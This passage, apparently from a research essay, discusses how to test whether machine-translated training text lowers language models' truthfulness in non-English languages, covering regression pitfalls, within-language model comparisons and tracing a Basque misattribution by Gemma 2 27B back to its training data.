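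Including the amount of text helps only if the two vary separately. If their correlation is −0.9, the uncertainty in β₁ is about 2.3 times what it would be with no correlation. The 54 languages for which Schwenk and colleagues published totals would then be about as informative as ten languages in which the two were uncorrelated. The equation should also include tokenisation, distance from English, the quality of the test translation and the model's later training, and ten languages are too few to estimate that many effects.

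The available measure of machine translation (MT) is also poor, because Thompson and colleagues' counts are old and include human translations and original texts. If 60% of the variation in these counts reflected real differences in MT and the rest were random error, a regression with the counts as the only predictor would estimate the effect at 60% of its true size. Systematic errors, such as counting human-translated scripture in small African languages as MT, could bias the estimate in either direction.

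Even a precise regression would give only an average association. A negative β₁ could result from mistranslated facts, poor source pages or missing local knowledge, and the regression would not show which. A β₁ near zero could mean that MT is harmless, or that the true facts it adds offset the false ones. The regression would be most useful for ruling out a very large effect, if languages with a lot of MT scored as well as similar languages with little.

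Comparing two models within each language would be more informative than comparing results across languages, provided the models differ mainly in whether their developers removed machine-translated text from the training data. Script, distance from English and the test questions would then be the same for both models. If removing machine-translated text improved truthfulness most in the languages that had the most of it, the evidence that this text harms truthfulness would be much stronger.

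Tracing individual errors would give more direct evidence. Calvo Figueras and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B in English and Basque who wrote "You cannot find peace by avoiding life". The English answer was that people often attribute it to Virginia Woolf but that there is no definitive proof. The Basque answer named the psychologist Abraham Maslow, with no caveat. A mistranslated page could produce this pattern, but the Basque answer could just as easily be a hallucination.

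Researchers would need a model with public training data to tell whether a false answer came from mistranslation or invention. They could search that data for Basque pages that credit Maslow, check whether any are faulty translations of pages that credit Woolf, and retrain a small model without the faulty pages. If the error disappeared while other answers stayed the same, they would have traced it to those pages. If the search found no such pages, that would suggest the model invented the answer. Repeating this for a few hundred false answers would give an estimate of how many come from mistranslation, which average scores can't provide.
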